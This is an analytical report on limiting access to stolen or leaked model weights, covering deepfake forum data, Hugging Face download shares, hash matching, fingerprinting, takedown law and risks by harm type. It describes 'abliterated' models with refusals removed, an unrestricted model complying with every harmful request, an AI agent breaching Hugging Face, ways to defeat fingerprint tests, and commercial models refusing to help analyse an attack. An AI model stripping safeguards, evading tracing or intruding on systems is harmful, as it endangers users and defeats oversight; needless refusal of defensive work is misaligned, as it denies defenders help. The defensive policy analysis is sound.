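They used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the events. For each deepfake section of a forum, they built a weighted average of other pornographic sections of the same forum that had followed a similar path before 28 April. If the deepfake section then rose above this average, they treated the gap as the effect of the events. To see how unusual a gap was, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. A section that ranks first among 27 has the most extreme change, which would happen by chance about once in 27 times.

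| Section of the forum | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, posts of deepfakes | 737 more | 1 of 27 |
| Forum A, newly active contributors | 111 more | 1 of 27 |
| Forum B, posts labelled AI-generated | 103 more | 1 of 51 |
| Forum B, posts labelled fakes | 17 more | 23 of 43 |
| Forum B, posts labelled celebrities | 65 fewer | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, posts in a section for requests | 3,294 more | 1 of 10 |

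People used the 4chan section mainly to request deepfakes. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Many seemed to be about private individuals, such as the poster's classmates or coworkers.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown moved activity to other sites without reducing it overall. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but displacement probably accounts for only part of the rise. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 134 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), while Forum A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than its average by the end, but probably not by enough to explain the whole increase.

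Better AI tools are another likely cause. AI-generated images were becoming easier to make throughout 2025. The sections used for comparison contained other kinds of pornography, so they would not have shown the same growth even if Congress had not acted and MrDeepfakes had stayed open. Activity on Forum A had also begun to rise in March, before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British one. An outage on 4chan in the second half of April makes the comparison there less reliable.

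The study provides even less evidence about model weights. Civitai announced its ban in May 2025, so any effect on these forums is hard to separate from the effects of other events that spring. The study counted posts and contributors, and one person can post hundreds of images made with a model downloaded years earlier. The results give reason to doubt that the ban caused a large fall in deepfakes on these forums, but deepfakes might have increased even more without it.

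The published cases can't show how often takedowns succeed, for the same reason that Costeja's fame can't show how often delisting backfires. If a developer notices a leak within an hour and the host deletes the only copy, there may be nothing to report. People are also most likely to save copies of popular models.

Hugging Face could fill much of this gap with the download counts it already keeps. It could compare total monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Runway's page and every known copy, before and after August 2024. A comparison with similar models that stayed up would show how much of any fall was due to age. The counts would leave out BitTorrent and private sharing, but they would show how many downloads moved to other pages on Hugging Face and how many stopped on the platform altogether.

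## Could hosting and search friction limit access to escaped model weights?

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a company's best language model and uploads them to Hugging Face. By the time the company notices the next morning, a few hundred people have the files, someone is sharing them through BitTorrent, and a hobbyist has posted a compressed version under another name. Hosting platforms, search engines and cloud companies can each make it harder for others to get a copy. Nobody seems to have measured how well such obstacles work on escaped weights, so estimates have to rely on tests of the tools and on how people respond to similar obstacles elsewhere.

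### How many downloads go through one platform

A few platforms can greatly limit access to escaped weights only if most people get their models there. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe Hugging Face as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models. Several of them work for the company, and they used its complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They found 2.2 billion downloads, counting at most one per user per day.

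There appear to be no published figures for how downloads divide between Hugging Face and its rivals. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) name ModelScope, a Chinese hosting platform, as another channel that can carry meaningful traffic. They also point out that a company may download a model once and run it on its own computers for many users. Hugging Face could therefore handle most downloads and still have little influence over how much people use a model.

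Hugging Face's share of a leaked model's downloads limits how much it can reduce them by acting alone. If it handled 80% of downloads, and half of those people found the model elsewhere after a takedown, total downloads would fall by 40%. If none of them did, total downloads would fall by 80%, the largest reduction possible.

Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 of the about 1.88 million models on Hugging Face accounted for 49.6% of downloads, and the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6%. If Hugging Face checked a model's page only when it reached 200 downloads, it could skip more than half of its pages and still examine those responsible for nearly all downloads, but each model would already have been downloaded 200 times before it was checked.

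Many people also get models from intermediaries, who compress or repackage other developers' work. One intermediary, the account lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. If it repackaged an escaped model, the copy could spread quickly, but Hugging Face would need to act against only one account.

The same figures provide rare evidence of demand for a model after its withdrawal. Two pages offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 received 3.5% of the downloads, more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most popular single entry that year. Runway's original page dated from 2022, so these were evidently copies that other people uploaded around the time Runway removed it. Some of the downloads probably came from software that fetches the model automatically, but demand for other people's copies clearly remained high after the removal.

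An escaped frontier model would probably attract fewer downloaders than Stable Diffusion. Lambert and Brand track roughly 1,500 language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about 75% of downloads. The most capable models are much larger, and few people have the hardware to run them.

### Takedowns and exact matching

The simplest measure is takedown on notice, in which someone reports a page and the host removes it. The developer has to find each page first, so this works best when uploaders use the model's real name. A copy called "Test model" may stay up for months. People can also download the files before the host removes them.

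Hash matching can stop a known file before anyone downloads it. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and the same file always produces the same string. One common function, SHA-256, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. A host can calculate the hash of every upload and reject any file whose hash is on a list of hashes of escaped files. Renaming a file does not change its hash, which depends only on the contents.

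People do sometimes preserve exact copies. LibreAGI, a members-only archive, shares open-weight models through BitTorrent. On 30 November 2026, it listed 33 models totalling about 936 gigabytes. Twenty-three were "abliterated", meaning someone had altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. According to PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, the files for all 33 exactly matched those on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could recognise every one if someone uploaded them again after a ban.

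That success rate would not apply to people trying to avoid a filter. Archivists want exact copies because a matching hash proves that a file is genuine, while someone reposting a banned model has good reason to change it. LibreAGI's members also exchange files directly, without a host that could check them. They earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model with only one copy left, which should help keep unpopular files available. The archive is still tiny, and all the original pages were still on Hugging Face on 1 December.

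Hash matching misses quantised copies, because changing even one weight out of billions gives a file a completely different hash. Splitting the model into files of a different size also changes the hashes. A host that wants to catch altered copies has to look for a feature that these changes leave intact.

### Recognising altered copies

A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model even after someone has altered it. A developer can insert one by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If another model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy or descendant of the original.

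The developer has to insert this kind of fingerprint before the weights escape, and further training may erase it. *DNF* (2026) trained fingerprinted models on about 10,000 ordinary examples. Of two earlier methods, HashChain lost all of its fingerprints and IF kept all of them. Merging a fingerprinted model with another model also removed most of HashChain's fingerprints once the two were blended in roughly equal parts. *FPEdit* (2025) likewise found that fingerprints generally weakened as the other model's share grew, although one method survived every blend tested.

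Other methods use a fingerprint the model already has, so a developer can apply them after a theft. *SELF* (2025) describes one that compares mathematical properties of the weights. The method recognised fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, including some that an earlier method had missed, as well as merged models and models with some weights removed. A hosting platform could use this method because it has the model files.

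LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), looks for prompts that make a model and its descendants respond in the same characteristic way. It can therefore test a model that is available online even if its weights are not published. The ranges below cover two original models and two levels of access to the suspect model.

| Method | Change to the model | Share recognised |
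|---|---|---|
| HashChain | Further training | 0% |
| IF | Further training | 100% |
| LLMPrint | Further training | 88.3 to 97.8% |
| LLMPrint | Quantisation | 87.5 to 96.9% |
| LLMPrint | Merging | 64 of 70 (91.4%) |

LLMPrint also wrongly matched between 0 and 0.6% of unrelated models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so at a false positive rate of 0.6%, searching the whole platform for one escaped model would produce about 12,000 false alarms.

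To get no more than 100 false alarms, the rate would have to be below 0.005%. Confirming a rate that low would take a test on about 60,000 unrelated models without a single mistake, because a method that makes no mistakes on *n* unrelated models could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). A host could use a less accurate method if it scanned only models of a similar size and design and had a person check every match.

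These tests mostly used changes that people make for ordinary reasons. An uploader who can run the fingerprint test could keep changing the model until the test no longer finds a match. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that people can defeat such tools with some effort, but argue that the tools make anonymous misuse harder and help to trace a model afterwards. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models as a research need.

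Fingerprinting should be easier to apply to a stolen private model than to an open-weight one. Llama 2 has many lawful descendants, so a host can't tell from a match alone whether to remove a model. If a company never published its model, every public copy or descendant is unauthorised. The company would still have to give each host enough information to recognise a model it had kept secret.

### Gates, search results and cloud services

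Hosts can also require people to log in and accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading a model. Asking people only to accept conditions does little to limit access. Stokel-Walker describes an abliterated version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face users can download this way. Individual approval is a stronger obstacle, but LLaMA leaked from the researchers Meta had approved after only a week.

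A gate is rarely the best response to escaped weights, because a host that recognises them can delete them. Gates are more useful before an intended release. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, first let selected security partners test the model, then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, use this as an example of how to release a model in stages.

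Z.AI lost control of GLM-5.3 when it published the weights. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that the model wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. With its restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The cyberattack model that Hugging Face removed was a version of GLM-5.3, and its uploader still had other unrestricted models on the platform.

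Search engines can deindex pages that offer escaped weights, and a hosting platform can leave a model out of its own search results. Neither stops someone who has a direct link or belongs to a forum where people share links. These measures are more likely to affect people who are browsing. Someone who searches Hugging Face for "uncensored" may have no particular model in mind and will choose from whatever appears.

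Cloud companies can refuse to run a model. Of these measures, only this one can affect people who already have the files, and it should matter most for models too large for a home computer. Refusing is easiest for a company that offers its customers a list of models, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2, because it knows what it is running. A company that only rents out computers may not know what its customers have installed. To find out, it would have to inspect private files or watch for signs of a particular model, and law-abiding customers might object to either.

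The effect of a refusal also depends on what other companies do. If nine out of ten cloud providers turn a customer away, the customer may go to the tenth. Someone with enough money can buy the hardware instead, and a small model doesn't need a cloud service.

### What the law can require

Meta could ask platforms to delete LLaMA, and copyright law gives them a strong reason to cooperate. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright holder can send a host a notice identifying an infringing file, and the host avoids liability if it promptly removes the file. The uploader can object, and the host can then restore the file unless the copyright holder goes to court. Similar rules protect search engines that remove links.

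This procedure is quick, but it may lack a sound legal basis for model weights. Copyright protects works by human authors, whereas software sets the weights automatically during training, and courts have not settled whether weights qualify. Trade secret law is another option against a thief, but getting a court order takes longer, and a secret can lose its protection once it is widely known.

The European Commission gained a different power on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This wording comes from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, an official text dated 27 July 2026 that includes that year's amendments and marks no change to this article.

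The Commission can enforce its request with a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). It may first negotiate with the provider and make any commitments binding. Christoph considered the office responsible for this work seriously understaffed and cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

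Article 93 applies to providers and does not mention copies held by anyone else. The Commission could order a company to take down its own download page or stop offering the model through its website. It could perhaps also order the company to look for copies and report them, as a measure to reduce the risk. But the article does not allow it to order Hugging Face to delete a stranger's upload, Google to deindex a page, or a private individual to erase a file.

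Someone who alters escaped weights and publishes the result might become a provider under the EU's rules. Tse and colleagues explain that this can happen when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission would still have to identify that person, and people who only keep or repost the original would not meet this test.

The power may add little for stolen weights, since the developer already wants the copies gone. It would be more useful against a developer that tolerates a leak, as Mistral did with miqu, or refuses to withdraw a dangerous release. Many such developers would be outside Europe. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of the platform's downloads. A large fine may worry a company that does business in the EU, but a developer that only publishes free files has less to lose.

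### How escaped weights differ from a delisted page

Delisting works largely because people don't know what they are missing, but someone looking for a leaked model usually knows its name and has probably read about the leak. If the model is missing from Hugging Face, they know to look elsewhere.

People who know what they want can still give up, though. In the film experiment by Sivan and colleagues, most would-be pirates gave up once legal copies were easier to find. They had a good substitute, and people who want an escaped model often do too, because they can lawfully download an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

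Hosting and search friction deters more people from using an escaped model when a substitute is available, but it doesn't necessarily prevent more harm. If a fraudster switches from a stolen model to a lawful one that writes equally convincing messages, the victims are no better off.

Timing also matters more for weights than for articles about a person. Each search for a person's name is a new chance to find an article, so delisting still helps when it comes years late. But someone who downloads a model once can use it offline indefinitely. Suppose 10,000 people would eventually download a leaked model, half of those remaining do so each day, and a takedown stops 80% of those who don't yet have it. A takedown after one day would stop 4,000 people, while one after a week would stop about 60.

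| Time of takedown | Already have the model | Never get it | Reduction in downloaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | 285 | 7,772 | 78% |
| After 1 day | 5,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| After 3 days | 8,750 | 1,000 | 10% |
| After 7 days | 9,922 | 62 | 0.6% |

These numbers are invented, and real demand can last much longer. People were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 in large numbers three years after its release, so even a late takedown can affect many future users. But if a model attracts a burst of curiosity and is soon out of date, a host may have to act within hours. Hash matching is fast enough for that if the developer supplies the hashes at once, but manual review may be too slow.

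Reposting is also a bigger problem for weights than for delisted articles. A reposted model works wherever it is hosted, but a new page repeating a delisted story does as much damage as the original only if it appears in searches for the name of the person in the story.

Other differences make friction more effective for weights. A news article loads in a second, while a large model can take hours to download and needs expensive hardware to run. Businesses also have good reason to avoid stolen weights, because building a product on them could lead to a lawsuit and alarm customers. Their avoidance could greatly reduce total use, but these businesses are mostly not the users people fear. Copyright is unlikely to deter criminals who are already willing to commit fraud.

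The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes removal by hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but says that motivated ones can still get a model that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. This distinction is plausible and fits the research on piracy and censorship, but the report gives no figures for how many malicious users are casual.

### Sexual deepfakes, fraud and mass-casualty attacks

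Sexual deepfakes are the best case for friction because much of their harm is cumulative. If fewer people can easily make them, there should be fewer victims. Many users probably would not spend an evening finding a banned model and learning to run it. Removing a model that imitates a particular woman may also protect her directly.

Hosting and search friction would probably achieve less in practice, for two reasons. First, many home computers can run image models, so cloud companies have little influence over them, and general image-editing models can replace the banned ones. Second, the harm to an individual victim can resemble threshold harm, because one classmate with a working model is enough to cause it. Stopping 80% of casual users would still be a considerable achievement, though it would not help the victims of the other 20%.

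Fraud is also cumulative, but fraudsters are often organised. An obstacle that stops unskilled criminals from finding a model has less effect if someone sells them a finished tool. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, underground markets already sell AI tools that reduce the skill needed for cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues describe the same process for open-weight models, in which a skilled team removes the safeguards once and republishes the model for people without those skills to download.

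A takedown could still help by forcing criminals to pay for something they would otherwise get free. A modest rise in costs may deter someone who sends millions of fraudulent messages for a small profit on each, but it won't deter a gang that expects to steal millions from one company. Whether friction prevents much fraud therefore depends on the price of the next best tool, for which there are no good public figures.

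A takedown that stops most downloaders may barely reduce the danger of mass-casualty misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, because one capable group with a copy could be enough to cause the harm. A group willing and able to carry out an attack would also have a strong reason to save a copy on the first day of the leak.

Dangerous tools may also be available without a leak. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the safety report by the British institute BISI, says that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. So about 14% of the best tools are both risky and freely available. Removing one stolen language model would leave all of them online.

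This doesn't make the stolen model harmless. Specialised biological tools are of little use to people who don't understand them, and a general model might supply some of the missing guidance. Delaying an attacker who needs that guidance could matter even if they eventually get the model. The safety report lists systems that check orders for synthetic DNA as one defence against biological attacks. An afternoon's delay wouldn't give suppliers time to introduce such checks, but if a few months allowed more of them to do so, the model could be less dangerous by the time the attacker got it.

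### Is recall worth attempting?

Many developers and safety researchers start from the fact that nobody can reverse a release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can withdraw every copy of a published model. Tse and colleagues agree, and conclude that developers should focus on measures that take effect before release or stay with the weights afterwards. They favour removing hazardous material from the training data, because users cannot easily reactivate something a model never learned. The safety report says this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely.

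Although a release can't be undone, access to the weights need not stay equally easy for everyone. According to the safety report itself, takedowns deter casual users. Advice about when to release a model also doesn't help once the weights have been stolen. Better security could prevent some thefts, but after a theft, the company still has to choose between trying to limit access and doing nothing.

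Those who consider the spread of weights irreversible can answer that friction may give developers false confidence. A company that believes it can recall most copies might accept more risk when it publishes a model, or spend less on protecting a private one. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but the possibility is a good reason to treat a takedown as a way to reduce damage rather than a safeguard to rely on in advance.

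Another approach is to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Tse and colleagues say a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. By this standard, a recall is most valuable when the escaped model is far ahead of every open-weight model, and it loses value as open-weight models catch up. If they are less than a year behind, a successful recall delays access to the escaped model's abilities by less than a year.

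That may be enough time to fix software vulnerabilities the model can exploit or to warn likely targets. The argument for delay is strongest when defenders know how to use the time, and much weaker for sexual deepfakes because potential victims have few ways to prepare.

But judging each model separately can hide a growing danger. The safety report and Tse and colleagues both warn that small increases in risk can add up across successive releases. This applies to recalls too, because if a host leaves up one stolen model that is only slightly better than the open-weight ones, the next stolen model will also look like a small step. Marginal risk is also hard to estimate within hours of a leak, when a takedown would do the most good.

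Others worry that added friction would hinder people who use open-weight models lawfully. Researchers need access to weights to study how a model works or check a developer's claims about it, and smaller organisations can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Security teams may need models without the usual restrictions. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, because commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

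Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing models' restrictions, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". On this view, a host should not assume that someone who downloads an unrestricted model plans to do harm. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the restrictions themselves, but that distributing such models to everyone is different.

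The strongest reply to these worries is that recalling escaped weights need not affect open-weight models. GLM 5.2 was released lawfully, so Hugging Face could have used it even if every platform had been deleting stolen models. A rule that covers only weights a developer never chose to publish would not affect most research. Researchers who want to study a stolen model could ask the developer for supervised access, though the developer might refuse those it expects to be critical.

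How narrowly the rule applies in practice depends on the detection tools and on who can challenge a decision. Fingerprinting can flag unrelated models, and a cloud company that inspects its customers' files to find one stolen model can find many other things. Hosts have the same incentive as search engines and small newspapers to remove whatever someone complains about. An uploader knows when a model has disappeared and can object, unlike a publisher whose article Google has delisted. But people who would have used the model may never find out why it is gone.
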